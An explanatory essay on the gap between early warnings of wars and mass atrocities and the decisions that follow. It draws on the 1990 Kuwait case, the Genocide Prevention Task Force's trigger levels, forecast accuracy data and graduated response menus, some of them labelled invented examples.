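# Linking early warnings to prepared response options and decision points

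## Why a warning alone often produces no decision

Early warning means collecting and interpreting signs of a coming crisis so that people with power can act before it begins. Governments, the United Nations, regional organisations and aid agencies run early warning systems for wars, mass killings, famines and floods. Much of the work in the field has gone into improving forecasts through better data, better indicators and models that rank countries by risk. Yet good forecasts have often reached the right officials in time without changing what they did. The usual name for this failure to take preventive action after a credible warning is the warning-response gap.

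One proposed remedy leaves the forecast unchanged but has officials agree in advance what level of warning obliges them to look at a case, which responses they will choose among, who has to choose and by when, and what money and legal authority will be available. A warning tied to response options, a decision-maker and a deadline is a linked warning. A bare alert describes a danger without giving response options or a decision deadline. For years, a bare alert was enough to meet the official US definition of strategic warning, whatever the recipient did with it. CIA's *Strategic Warning* quotes that definition from the military's dictionary: "A notification that enemy-initiated hostilities may be imminent."

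The standard explanation for the gap between warning and decision comes from *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (1997), by Alexander George, a political scientist at Stanford, and Jane Holl, who directed the Carnegie Commission on Preventing Deadly Conflict. They start from a mismatch between analysts and political leaders. Analysts want to warn as early as possible because that leaves more time and easier options. But acting on an early warning means a leader has to make a hard choice on thin evidence before events force it, when waiting might make the choice unnecessary. So leaders put it off. A better forecast may then change nothing, because a leader who dislikes the choice can defer it for two months as easily as for two weeks. The problem is made worse because action is usually easiest when the evidence for it is weakest.

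### Kuwait, July 1990

Iraq's build-up against Kuwait, which George and Holl use as an illustration, shows how much warning a government can have without deciding anything. On 17 July 1990 Saddam Hussein publicly attacked Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates over their oil policies. His army invaded on 2 August. The American military had rehearsed this very case. Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East, already held a written scenario of an Iraqi invasion of Kuwait, and from 20 to 28 July its staff were running an exercise on the defence of the Arabian Peninsula. Brian Shellum's 1997 chronology for the US Defense Intelligence Agency, or DIA, gives the sequence day by day:

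| Date | Iraqi build-up | What the analysts concluded |
|---|---|---|
| 19 July | Two divisions move towards the border | The DIA's senior officer for the Middle East writes that this is "not a rehearsal"; the message goes on to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| 20 July | Tank and artillery battalions appear 30 miles north of Kuwait | A DIA digest calls significant force unlikely and small incursions possible |
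| 21–22 July | Parts of two more armoured divisions arrive; analysts count 305 tanks and 198 artillery pieces | Alert level III, "increased threat" |
| 24–25 July | Forces are now sufficient to invade | Alert level II, "significant threat"; Iraq could take all of Kuwait in five days |
| 27 July | Supply units move south | A digest reports that tensions are subsiding; DIA officers tell Kuwait's ambassador that Iraq will invade |
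| 1 August | Artillery reaches forward assembly areas | Alert level I; invasion is imminent |

Iraq had more than 100,000 troops on the border by 25 July, according to Al-Monitor (2015). That day the CIA's *National Intelligence Daily for Wednesday, 25 July 1990* (1990) judged that Iraq was probably not bluffing, although its first move was likely to be limited. Charles Allen, the intelligence officer responsible for warning, went further and concluded about a week ahead that Iraq would invade. Allen described failing to persuade the people above him in an interview used in *When Will We Listen?* (Mitzel, 1997), a research paper for the US Air War College.

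Raising the alert level changed what intelligence staff did, but it did not link warning to response, because no policymaker had to make a decision when the level went up. The DIA chronology defines a level as an expression of "intelligence interest and concern". When it rose, staff asked for more imagery, set up a working group and, according to a later history by the DIA (2015), wrote special assessments twice a day from 23 July. Central Command's commander briefed the defence secretary on deployment options on 31 July. According to the chronology, the commander presented military options to President Bush on 2 August, the day of the invasion and nine days after his own command had gone to level II.

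### Why leaders wait

George and Holl give several reasons for this kind of passivity, and most of them appear in the record of July 1990. The first is that the stakes look low. Leaders judge a distant crisis by how much it would harm their own country, and the United States had no treaty obliging it to defend Kuwait.

The signs were also mixed. In a single assessment on 25 July, the DIA described Iraq as "unlikely to use military pressure" but also as gathering enough force to overrun Kuwait. Two days later, the agency's digest reported falling tension while its officers were telling the Kuwaiti ambassador the opposite. A minister who preferred to wait could have quoted the DIA in support.

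Interpreting such signs requires a theory, and George and Holl find the available theories weak. Troops on a border are as consistent with a bluff as with an invasion. Most governments relied on a rule of thumb, that Arab states do not attack one another, and guessed at what a rational Saddam would want. James Baker, the secretary of state, later wrote, in a passage Mitzel quotes, that "no realistic calculation of his interests could have foreseen a full-scale invasion". Allen had noticed that the force was much larger than Iraq needed to seize a disputed oil field, which counted against a bluff. The administration relied instead on Arab leaders who knew Saddam personally, and as late as 31 July the king of Jordan and the president of Egypt were reassuring Washington. The error was not new. The Los Angeles Times' *Why the U.S. Didn’t Know* reported that the CIA's director, Robert Gates, acknowledged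 to a congressional committee in 1992 that the agencies had badly misread Iraq's intentions after its war with Iran.

Fear of false alarms discourages officials from acting even when the forecast is good. A false alarm here is a warning that sets off a response although the feared event would not have happened. A former DIA officer writes in The Cipher Brief that an official who acts on a mistaken warning faces visible, personal consequences, while one who ignores a correct warning shares the blame with colleagues, predecessors and the institution. He is drawing on experience and has no data, but this would explain why a careful official can still wait when a forecast is right two times in three.

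Overload can also keep a warning from producing a decision. The CIA's daily report of 25 July opened with Iraq and Kuwait, then covered rebels in Monrovia, housing for returning Soviet troops, China's trade surplus, a falling stock market in Taiwan and a planned treaty between Germany and the Soviet Union. The treaty was part of the end of the Cold War, which was taking up much of Washington's attention that summer.

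Leaders also fear that a small first step will draw them into larger ones. If a government sends a few aircraft and the other side ignores them, the government must send more or back down in public. Baker recalled that most American allies spent the spring and summer of 1990 worrying that the United States would overreact to Saddam.

Better forecasting can make warning signs less ambiguous and false alarms rarer, and better theory would help analysts tell a bluff from real preparation. But better forecasting can do little when a leader thinks the stakes are low, is dealing with several other crises, or fears where a first step might lead. This is the strongest part of George and Holl's case, and it does not depend on their interpretation of any one crisis.

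They contrast these situations with surprise attack, which is the easier case even though warnings of it have often been ignored. An army that learns it is about to be attacked raises readiness, disperses its aircraft and calls up reserves, and planners have settled most of these steps beforehand. Nobody has to argue over whether to defend the country. When the danger is a civil war abroad or an attack on another country, officials tend to start thinking about a response only after the warning arrives. A settled response gets a government moving quickly, but officials can still undo it if they read the signs too hopefully. Kuwait itself was in the easier position and put its forces on full alert on 17 July, the day of Saddam's speech, but it stood some of them down around 25 July in the hope that talks would succeed.

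### A consequence nobody stated

Washington did not tell Iraq what would follow an invasion. On 24 July it sent tanker aircraft to an exercise with the United Arab Emirates as a sign of concern, but the same day the State Department's spokeswoman, Margaret Tutwiler, told reporters that the United States had no special defence commitment to Kuwait. MERIP's *Washington Watch* (1991) lists her remark with two others. On 25 July the American ambassador, April Glaspie, told Saddam that her government took no view on his border dispute, and two days before the invasion John Kelly, an assistant secretary of state, repeated that there was no commitment. Representative Lee Hamilton later argued that such statements had invited the attack. Joseph Wilson, then deputy head of the Baghdad embassy, put part of the responsibility on Congress. In ADST's *A Bum Rap for April Glaspie* (2016), a set of diplomats'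 recollections, he says that Congress forced the executive branch to declare that it had no legal obligation to defend Kuwait.

The evidence is mixed on whether a clear threat would have stopped Saddam. On 25 July, the CIA's analysts thought that the mild reactions so far had encouraged him, and that he feared a larger operation would bring in the United States. They also noted that Iraq had threatened Kuwait in 1961 and 1973 and had backed down under concerted pressure. Mitzel points out that in 1961 Britain had put troops into Kuwait before Iraq could move.

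By contrast, *The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered* (2023), a later study of Iraqi, American and British archives, traces the invasion to Saddam's belief that the United States and Israel were already working to destroy his regime and that Kuwait's rulers were part of the plot. He already expected a threat from Washington, so receiving one might have confirmed his belief. The Kuwait case therefore cannot prove that a stated consequence would have prevented the war, but it does show that nobody had to settle that question while there was still time. With a deadline in late July, officials would have had to debate both possibilities and choose.

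### The parts of a linked warning

George and Holl propose planning responses before the events occur. For a given country, analysts can often foresee the cues that would matter, such as a massing of troops or a cancelled election. Officials can then match each cue with the responses worth considering (George and Holl list eleven kinds). When a cue appears, officials can start by choosing from a short list.

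A working arrangement needs four parts, and the summer of 1990 gives an idea of what each would have looked like:

- A trigger is a condition agreed in advance whose fulfilment starts a review or an action. Alert level II, which Central Command declared on 24 July, could have served.
- Graduated options are prepared responses ordered from cheap and reversible to costly and hard to reverse. The tanker exercise belongs near the cheap end. A public statement of consequences would come somewhere above it, then combat aircraft, then ground troops.
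- A decision point is a set moment at which a named person or body must choose an option or record a refusal. The National Security Council might have had 48 hours from the trigger.
- The means are the money, people and legal authority to carry out the choice. If Wilson's recollection is right, this part was missing in 1990 even for a spoken threat.

Of these, the decision point does most to stop a leader from putting the matter off, because a recorded refusal can be traced to the person who made it. The options ease some of the fear of being drawn in, because leaders can see the next steps, and where they might stop, before they take the first. A leader who does not care about the country concerned can still meet every deadline and refuse every time, because nothing in the arrangement gives him a greater stake in the outcome.

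Designers of such a system also have to decide how much the trigger does by itself. It can set off an automatic review, in which officials must consider the case but still choose what action to take. The Genocide Prevention Task Force, an American panel, later proposed this kind of review for mass atrocities. The trigger can also set off an automatic action, which is a specified step taken without a new decision.

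An automatic review at level II would have brought Kuwait to the attention of the president's advisers around 24 July, but they might well have listened to the king of Jordan and done nothing. An automatic action, such as sending aircraft to the Gulf, would have avoided that hesitation, whatever friendly governments in the region advised. But if Saddam's fear of an American plot was as real as the archives suggest, those aircraft could have hastened the invasion. This suggests keeping automatic action for steps that require few resources, are easy to reverse and do no harm when the alarm is false, and leaving the rest to review, which means that some delay will always be possible for the gravest steps.

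Nearly three decades after George and Holl wrote, links of either kind are still uncommon in conflict prevention. In *Warning Without Response*, an essay for New York University's Center on International Cooperation, Monnier, Benett and colleagues report that even robust early warning systems are "seldom connected" to actions designed to prevent conflict. This is their judgement of the field, and they do not count how many systems have such a link. The causes they name are unclear triggers for response, ambiguous mandates and, in many places where the data show conflict about to break out, no operational capacity to respond quickly. Decision-makers still ask for more data and more certainty before they act. Among other changes, Monnier and colleagues want clear thresholds for action, response protocols shared between agencies, and flexible, multi-year funding from donors.

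## Setting the warning levels that trigger a review

Monnier and colleagues blame the gap partly on unclear triggers. Long before they wrote, the Genocide Prevention Task Force had tried to supply clear ones for mass killings. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum, the US Institute of Peace and the American Academy of Diplomacy convened the task force, which addressed its advice to the president who would take office in January 2009. *Preventing Genocide* (2008), its report, calls for acute warning of genocide or mass atrocities to become an "automatic trigger" of policy review. Under Recommendation 2-5, the national security advisor would set up the mechanism.

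### The Atrocities Watchlist

The mechanism relies on a document that already existed, the classified Atrocities Watchlist. The warning staff of the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates assessments across the American intelligence agencies, had issued it every quarter since 1999. The short list placed countries at different levels of concern and briefly described what was happening in each and what might change. Copies reportedly went to offices in the State and Defense departments, the aid agency USAID and the National Security Council.

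The early-warning chapter of *Preventing Genocide* reports what current and former officials told the task force about the list. Several could not recall seeing or hearing of it. Many of those who knew it thought it fairly thorough and accurate, but most said it rarely named a place they did not already know to be in danger. Some added that anyone who followed the international news would have known too. The task force concluded that the list added only marginal value. The evidence was a sampling of opinion, including task force members' own experience of receiving the list, and the chapter gives no numbers.

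The task force mostly blamed what happened after the list went out. Nothing reliably linked it to closer analysis or to a process for generating action, so an official could agree with every entry and file it without acting. Some officials may have preferred this. According to the chapter, it is easier to defend never having been told of a danger than having known and chosen not to act. A list that only confirms what officials already know can still be useful if its entries oblige someone to act, and Recommendation 2-5 was meant to create that obligation.

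### Three levels of warning

The task force proposed three levels, based on the warning's severity and urgency, to avoid a single all-or-nothing trigger. The two upper levels would involve an Atrocities Prevention Committee, a new body with members from several agencies. Warnings at the highest level would go to the Deputies Committee of the National Security Council, where the second-ranking officials of the main departments meet.

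| Level | What sets it off | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Most acute | The watchlist, together with a request by any member of the Atrocities Prevention Committee | The Deputies Committee discusses policy options |
| Serious | For example, a high level of concern on the watchlist | The Atrocities Prevention Committee analyses the situation in more depth and prepares crisis response plans |
| Lowest | A country appears on the watchlist for the first time, returns to it or stays at moderate concern | Officials collect more information, consult independent experts and prepare crisis prevention plans |

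The lowest level is triggered almost automatically when a country appears on the list. At the highest level, a single member can request a meeting without persuading the others, which makes the request hard to block, but if nobody asks, the deputies need not meet. A neighbouring recommendation would let officials in the field reach the committee directly when their normal reporting lines are blocked. Recommendation 2-5 does not assign a probability to any level or set a deadline for what follows.

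Kenya's election of December 2007 illustrates how the lowest warning level could help. According to the task force, most analysts expected some violence, but none imagined its scale, speed or ferocity, and policymakers had to improvise without plans or money set aside. If the analysts' forecast had put Kenya on the watchlist at moderate concern, Recommendation 2-5 would have triggered a prevention plan without anyone having to predict how severe the violence would be.

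### Why the task force stopped at review

The task force thought it hard to specify which actions a warning should trigger, because each case is different. Perpetrators of past atrocities drove Armenians into exile in unlivable conditions, worked and starved Cambodians to death, and attacked Guatemalans with paramilitary death squads. A response designed for one of these cases would have been of little use in the others. Near-term warning signs vary as much. Hate radio preceded the genocide in Rwanda, but the task force had seen many places with pervasive hate speech and no mass killing, so an action tied to hate speech would often start unnecessarily.

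Its main aim was to make officials consider the situation. They could still discount the warning or decide that existing policy was enough, but they would find it much harder to avoid making a decision. The two lower levels prescribe only preparatory steps, such as collecting information and writing plans, which officials can take without knowing what kind of crisis is coming.

Even a review takes officials' time. The task force warned that a trigger that is too sensitive forces reviews so often that officials start to ignore it, while one that is too strict brings them in too late. It did not say where to set the levels between these extremes. *Taking Stock of Early Warning for Atrocity Prevention* (Zapata, 2021) reports one answer from a Holocaust Museum seminar for forecasters and policymakers. Participants thought a risk list should include as many countries as policymakers can realistically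 understand and address. This approach bases the length of the list on the time officials have, but does not establish how worried they should be about any country on it or how much they should spend at a given level of worry.

### How likely is likely enough

A preventive step is worth taking when the harm it can be expected to avert is greater than its cost:

p × H × s > c

Here p is the probability that the event will happen if nobody acts, H is the harm it would do, s is the share of that harm the step would avert, and c is the cost of the step in the same units as H. *Policy Implications of Statistical Estimates* (2020) makes a similar comparison for peacekeeping, where whether a deployment is worthwhile depends on its cost relative to continued fighting, how much it must reduce the chance of fighting, and how likely it is to achieve that reduction.

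An invented example shows how the formula produces warning levels. Suppose a mass killing would do 1,000 units of harm and a government can choose one of three steps. The small step costs 1 unit and averts 1% of the harm, the medium step costs 50 and averts 20%, and the large step costs 400 and averts 60%. The table gives each step's expected harm averted minus its cost.

| Probability of the killing | Small step | Medium step | Large step | Best choice |
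|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.5 | −40 | −370 | No step |
| 20% | 1 | −10 | −280 | Small |
| 40% | 3 | 30 | −160 | Medium |
| 70% | 6 | 90 | 20 | Medium |
| 90% | 8 | 130 | 140 | Large |

The best choice changes at three probabilities. The small step averts 10p on average and costs 1, so it is worth taking above 10%. The medium step averts more than it costs above 25%, but it beats the small step only when 200p − 50 exceeds 10p − 1, which is above about 26%. The large step averts more than it costs above about 67%, but it beats the medium step only when 600p − 400 exceeds 200p − 50, which is above 87.5%. Officials who compared the large step only with doing nothing would therefore take it much too early.

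Small forecast errors matter little near these boundaries. At 26%, for example, the small and medium steps differ by less than half a unit. But an error that leads officials to the wrong kind of step can cause large losses. If they take the large step when the true probability is 30%, they lose 220 units, whereas the medium step would have gained 10.

The boundaries also fall as the potential harm grows. If the killing would do 10,000 units of harm and the costs of the steps stay the same, the three boundaries fall to 1%, about 2.6% and 8.75%. So a government can reasonably treat a 5% chance of genocide as urgent and a 5% chance of a border skirmish as routine. Two governments with the same forecast can also reach different decisions because, as *Policy Implications of Statistical Estimates* points out, the costs of acting and of continued conflict differ between actors. George and Holl's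 leader who thinks the stakes are low is using a small H, so improving p will do little to change his decision.

### What the formula leaves out

The share of harm averted is usually the least certain number in the formula, although the example treats it as known. It can even be negative, as it might have been for aircraft sent to the Gulf in July 1990, and a step that makes things worse fails the test at every probability.

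The formula also covers a single choice at a single moment, but in practice officials can wait and look again. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018), which uses Pearl Harbor as its case, works out both which alert an analyst should issue and when. In its model the crisis always comes eventually, so no alert is truly false, "only premature". That assumption may suit a case like Pearl Harbor, but most atrocity warnings are not followed by killing.

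As officials wait, the probability usually becomes clearer, but their options get worse. Suppose the killing is 20% likely today and the medium step would avert 20% of the harm. The expected gain is 40 against a cost of 50, so officials decline. Three months later the killing is 60% likely, but the perpetrators have armed and the same step would now avert only 5% of the harm. The expected gain is 30, so officials should decline again, although the probability has tripled. If the levels were based on probability alone, this case would reach the deputies just as the medium step was losing its value. The task force included urgency in its levels, which allowed a case to move up while the options were still good.

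A war may be most likely to kill a few hundred people and still have a small chance of killing a hundred thousand, and that small chance can account for most of the expected harm. For this reason, Hegre, Vesco, Colaresi and colleagues (2025) argue in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* that a range of outcomes with probabilities serves policymakers better than one best guess.

Finally, the formula treats each warning separately, so it omits the effect of repeated false alarms on officials' willingness to read later warnings. It also takes the probability as given, although analysts who know what response a probability will trigger have reasons to raise or lower their estimates.

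### How often atrocity forecasts are right

The watchlist is classified, so outsiders cannot check its accuracy. The best public substitute is the Early Warning Project, which the Holocaust Museum runs with Dartmouth College. It forecasts new mass killings, in which armed groups deliberately kill at least 1,000 civilians of a particular group in their own country within a year. Its statistical model uses more than 30 variables, such as population size, infant mortality, coup attempts and earlier mass killings, to identify countries that resemble those where mass killings began in the past. Each year it ranks about 160 countries by their risk over the next two years, and the project usually treats the top 30 as high-risk.

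In the Early Warning Project's *Accuracy of Our Forecasting Model*, Vincent Bauer applied the version of the model in use in 2020 to every year from 1994. In that period 33 mass killings began, and in 21 of them (64%) the country had been in the top 30 beforehand. Missing data explain three of the twelve misses, among them Syria in 2011 and 2012. Bauer also tested a cut-off of 4% estimated risk, which gives a list of roughly the same length. It flagged 71% of the killings and produced about twenty false alarms for each one.

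Most of this record is a reconstruction. Only three mass killings began between the project's first forecast in 2015 and the analysis in 2020, and the top 30 included two of them. That result fits the longer record, but three cases are too few to confirm it.

The model ranks cases by risk fairly well. Given a random case in which a mass killing followed and a random case in which none did, it assigns a higher risk to the first about 85% of the time. But Bauer found no cut-off at which it produced more correct alarms than false ones. With a cut-off low enough to catch 80% of the killings, more than 95% of the alarms would be false.

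### Why rare events produce so many false alarms

Mass killings begin in only about 1% of countries in a year, so even a small error rate among the other countries produces more false alarms than there are mass killings. At that rate, about ten of every 1,000 forecasts would precede a mass killing. A model that catches seven of the ten and wrongly flags 14% of the other 990 cases raises 139 false alarms, about twenty for each killing it catches. If it wrongly flagged only 7%, it would still raise about ten for each killing it catches. For half of its alarms to be correct, it could wrongly flag no more than seven of the 990 cases, or 0.7%.

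This also makes overall accuracy a poor guide. A model that never forecast a mass killing would be right about 99% of the time but useless. *Toward robust early-warning models* (2015) instead asks the policymaker to decide how much worse it is to miss a crisis than to raise a false alarm, then chooses the cut-off that does the least damage by that standard. By the same logic, a list with twenty false alarms per killing is worth having only if the policymaker considers a missed killing more than twenty times as bad as a false alarm. Almost anyone would if an alarm led to a few days of extra analysis, but few governments would if it led to sending troops.

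Forecasts of existing wars do better because deaths are less rare where fighting is already under way, but they also produce many false alarms. The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS) forecasts deaths in armed conflict both by country and by square on a map grid. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) examines its forecast for the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in 19 squares, but only seven squares passed that level, so at least 12 of the predictions were false alarms. The forecast looked much like a blurred map of the previous year's deaths. The developers of a rival model, which predicted eight squares, chose this one example, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

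Other models have similar trouble with places where violence is new. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) describes a grid square in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, where more than 99% of the model's simulated outcomes had no deaths, but significant violence followed. The model estimated higher risk for places near active fighting, but its forecasts did not reliably identify which of them would see violence. A government that relied on such forecasts would get most of its warnings about places it was already watching, as officials had said of the Atrocities Watchlist.

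Some alarms that count as false in these evaluations may have been sound. Boko Haram's retreat in 2015 led a forecasting model to produce more false alarms in north-eastern Nigeria, but *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) argues that the long-term risk there had persisted, and that resources sent to such places might not be wasted. Prevention can also make a correct warning look wrong. In a statement from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), Hegre said on behalf of the VIEWS team that diplomacy, peacebuilding and humanitarian action can all change the course of a conflict. If diplomats prevented a killing, Bauer's figures would count the warning as a false alarm. Nobody knows how many such cases there were, but it would take a great many to change a ratio of twenty to one.

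### Which level a forecast can support

With twenty false alarms for each killing, a flagged country has about a one in 21 chance of a killing, or just under 5%. In the first invented example, where the killing does 1,000 units of harm, no step is worth taking at that probability. Taking the small step in all 21 countries would impose a burden equal to 21 units of harm and avert 10, while the medium step would impose a burden of 1,050 and avert 200.

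A review can change this by narrowing the list. Suppose officials review the 21 countries and reduce them to three, one of which is the real case. The medium step in all three then costs 150 and averts 200, so the reviews are worth doing if together they cost less than 50, or a little over 2 per country. The reviews have to be competent, because if officials dropped the real case half the time, the medium steps would avert only 100 on average and still cost 150. A flag can therefore be far too weak to justify action but strong enough to justify finding out more, which is another reason to stop at review.

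The project's list therefore suits the lowest of the task force's levels. The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024) recommends a similar use. It asks policymakers to consider whether they are paying enough attention to the risk in each of the top 30 countries. It recommends deeper study, which takes more resources, for countries where the risk is relatively high and there is an opportunity for prevention.

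The list could not trigger the highest warning level. In that edition, only four of 168 countries (Chad, Sudan, Burma and Pakistan) had an estimated two-year risk above 10%, so a trigger set at 50% would in practice never go off. The list is also slow. The forecast for 2024 and 2025 came out on 17 December 2024 and used data from 2023, so almost half the forecast period had already passed and the forecast did not reflect the 2024 violence against protesters in Bangladesh.

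An acute warning has to come from people who are following events as they happen, and in the American system many of them work in embassies. The task force found that embassies tended to report on the capital and neglect remote rural areas, if only because they lacked resources. It heard that this was true of the embassy in Kigali in 1994 and of reporting from Nairobi before the 2007–08 violence.

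## Writing a menu of graduated options

Deputies who receive a clear warning from an embassy and meet at once still need options to choose from. President Obama complained in a directive of August 2011 that by the time mass atrocities reached senior officials, the options had shrunk and the costs had risen. He also rejected the idea that the only choices were sending in the military or standing by. The directive appears at the start of the U.S. Army Peacekeeping and Stability Operations Institute's *Mass Atrocity Prevention and Response Options* (2012), one of two American handbooks meant to prepare options between those extremes before a crisis.

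"Consider sanctions" is not yet an option, because nobody could carry it out the next morning. A usable entry has to answer the questions that would otherwise take up the first weeks of a crisis. This invented one concerns six people who pay a militia:

| What the entry states | Example |
|---|---|
| Action | Freeze the accounts and property that six named people hold abroad |
| Purpose | Cut off the militia's pay and discourage other backers |
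| Who carries it out | The finance ministry, using names from the embassy |
| Lead time | Four weeks to assemble the evidence, then one day to announce |
| Cost | Staff time, lost business for some banks, a quarrel with the host government |
| Legal authority | A sanctions law that covers serious human rights abuses |
| How to reverse it | The ministry takes a name off the list |
| Sign for stepping up or ending | Step up if the pay continues through relatives; end if the militia leaves its camps for 60 days |

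The last two rows are there for leaders who fear that a small step will draw them into larger ones.

### From a list of responses to a handbook

George and Holl's eleven uses of warning already form a rough scale, from small steps, such as collecting more intelligence or consulting quietly, to large ones, such as staging a military demonstration. They propose raising readiness as warnings become more urgent, so even a weak warning leads to a small step, as it did in the arithmetic of warning levels.

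The American military had long planned this way against hostile states. Its flexible deterrent options are diplomatic, informational, military and economic actions that planners prepare before a crisis. Leaders can use them separately or together to discourage an opponent, and adjust them as the opponent reacts. The tanker exercise of July 1990 resembled one of these options.

Planners had done little of this for mass killing. Until shortly before 2010, no official document directed American forces to prepare to stop an atrocity, and those who considered the problem treated it as a lesser version of missions they already knew. Sarah Sewall, who had worked on peace operations at the Pentagon in the 1990s, started a project at Harvard in 2007 to change this. It produced *Mass Atrocity Response Operations* (2010), a handbook that Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy wrote with the army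 institute. Sewall and her colleagues argued that governments fail to act partly because nobody has worked out how soldiers would stop the killing, not only because leaders lack the will. The handbook takes planners from analysis of the mission through possible courses of action to the design of a plan, and has an annex on flexible deterrent options. Staff at US European Command tried it in a tabletop exercise in January 2010 and, by the project's own account, liked it. A tabletop exercise can test whether planners can use a handbook, but not whether the resulting plan would save anyone.

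The 2010 handbook concentrates on force after the killing has begun. At a workshop that December, participants returned repeatedly to what the army institute called an "Inchoate Middle Ground" beyond prevention. The 2012 handbook covers much more of that ground. It sorts about a hundred tools into three approaches:

- Suasion includes informal negotiations, fact-finding missions, policy statements and foreign aid.
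- Compellence includes asset freezes, embargoes, shows of force and blockades.
- Intervention runs from humanitarian assistance through no-fly zones and raids to a full military operation.

Port visits appear under both suasion and compellence. A warship in harbour may be a routine courtesy or a threat, depending on what the visiting government tells its hosts. This is one reason to state the purpose in each entry. The handbook is an informal white paper that no department has to follow.

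### One option through the planning steps

A hundred tools are too many to choose from in a crisis. The handbook's framework for reducing them to a plan has six steps, numbered 0 to 5. The asset freeze shows what planners would do at each step.

Step 0 is routine monitoring. For example, embassy staff who follow a border region notice who is paying young men to train, and keep the names on file even though no action is needed yet. At Step 1, officials identify the problem and give initial guidance. If the training camps double in size, senior officials tell a planning team from several departments what they want to prevent and which responses they rule out. They might rule out sending troops but not imposing sanctions.

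Step 2 is to analyze the situation. For the freeze, the team has to learn who controls the money, whether any of it is abroad, and what these people would do if they lost it. If all six keep their wealth in cattle and local cash, the option fails at this step, before a minister has announced it.

At Step 3, policy formulation, the team uses the handbook's list of common risks to compare the freeze with alternatives such as a private warning. The freeze might have no effect, provoke faster killing, rally people around the six out of national pride, or divide the government from partners whose banks keep the accounts open. The list also includes the risks of inaction, so the team must write down what will probably happen if it leaves the money alone. The army institute included these partly because it believes that government procedures emphasise the risks and drawbacks of acting and so bias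 policy towards doing nothing.

Step 4 turns the chosen policy into a plan. The finance ministry prepares six legal files, diplomats ask partner governments to act on the same day, and the embassy gets ready for retaliation against its staff. At Step 5, the ministry publishes the names and the team watches for the signs listed in the entry. If pay still reaches the camps through relatives, the team goes back to Step 2, because the framework is meant to be reused as the situation changes.

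### Whether the options work

A complete entry can still describe an ineffective measure. The largest attempt to find out which measures work is the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Tools for Atrocity Prevention* (2024). Its researchers screened more than 43,000 search results and selected 378 reports from 1990 to 2020, then added 78 from the next two years. The reports cover twelve kinds of tool. Two researchers independently read each report and recorded whether the tool seemed to reduce violence and what made it more or less effective.

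The researchers then counted findings as votes for or against each factor. A finding that a factor helps to prevent mass atrocities scores 1 point. Few studies look at mass atrocities directly, so the researchers also included findings about related outcomes, such as civil war, which score half a point because the evidence is indirect. Contrary findings subtract the same amounts, and unclear ones move the total towards zero by half as much. Suppose two studies of mass atrocities and four of related outcomes find that a tool works better when it starts early, which gives 4 points. If one study of a related outcome finds the opposite and two more find no clear effect, the total falls to 3, which the museum labels "moderate". Without one of the two unclear studies, it would be 3.25, or "stronger".

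So a single study can change a label, and the count gives a weak study as much weight as a careful one. Guidance on systematic reviews generally advises against this kind of vote counting, but the museum found the studies too different to combine any better way. Almost all of them only observe what happened after governments had chosen a tool.

The museum's summaries *Targeted sanctions*, *Mediation* and *Peace Operations* give these results:

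| Tool | Reports | Reports on mass atrocities | Did it help? | What went with success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted sanctions | 19 | 5 | Mixed findings | Little research evidence |
| Mediation | 138 | 7 | Mixed findings | International coordination, commitment, leverage, impartiality, no competing mediators |
| Peace operations | 129 | 9 | Mixed findings | Many troops, commitment, clear aims, an early start, the host's consent |

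A tool with mixed findings may still work. The museum explains in the executive summary of its review that whatever leads a government to choose a tool may also affect the tool's chance of success. If peacekeepers usually go to the worst wars, a lot of violence will follow their arrival even if they prevent some of it. But the findings are too mixed for the writers of a menu to promise officials a known effect. The share of harm averted, the least certain number in the cost formula, remains a guess for every tool the museum reviewed.

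Across several tools, the museum found relatively strong evidence that success is more likely when the outside government is committed, there is international coordination, the tools are used impartially, and several are used together. The evidence for combining tools suggests grouping options into packages rather than escalating one at a time. The evidence on commitment suggests that a mild step taken half-heartedly may achieve less than its place on the menu implies, although the link may partly reflect governments committing more readily where they expect to succeed.

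For sanctions, the best guidance comes from interviews with 15 former US officials. At least two-thirds named clear communication about what would trigger sanctions and what would end them as a factor. That supports writing both conditions into the entry, but it is the opinion of a small group that may not represent other practitioners. The interviews and the research conflicted on only one factor, whether to impose sanctions early or late. The museum therefore displays neither finding on timing, so anyone drafting a menu has to decide it on other grounds.

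### A menu for a violent election

In this fictional example, a country votes on 14 November 2027. The president wants a third term, both main parties employ armed youth groups, and 300 people died after the last election. In May, a foreign government with an embassy there writes the menu below, which runs roughly from the mildest option to the most serious.

| Option and purpose | Who, and on what authority | Cost | In place by | Lead time and latest start | How it ends | Sign for going further |
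|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra reporting from six rural districts, to see violence coming | Embassy and local rights groups; no new authority | $0.2m | 1 July | 4 weeks: 3 June | Staff return to the capital | Youth groups drill with weapons in two districts |
| Mediation, so that the loser goes to court and not into the streets | One mediator from the regional organisation; both parties agree | $1m | 1 October | 3 weeks: 10 September | Talks close | A party walks out or rejects the court |
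| Warning to both parties that organisers of violence will face sanctions | Ambassador, then foreign minister; existing powers | Small | 1 October | 2 weeks: 17 September | Minister withdraws it after a peaceful handover | A party leader calls for attacks on a community |
| Observers in the districts, to deter and record attacks | Regional organisation; the host invites them | $6m | 1 September | 8 weeks: 7 July | They leave after the final result | The host expels them, or attacks kill ten people in a week |
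| Asset freezes and travel bans, to punish organisers and cut their funds | Finance and interior ministries; sanctions law | $0.5m and a quarrel with the president | 15 November | 4 weeks: 18 October | Names come off after 60 days without attacks | Killings continue in three districts |
| Regional police, to guard towns and displaced people | Regional organisation; the host's consent or a UN mandate | $60m | 14 November | 20 weeks: 27 June | They leave on a fixed date unless leaders renew the mission | A fresh decision, outside this menu |

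The police are the most expensive option, but they must start by 27 June, earlier than the deadline for the observers and much earlier than the one for the mediator. Very few governments would commit $60 million in June to an election in November based on a forecast. Ranking the options only by cost would hide this problem.

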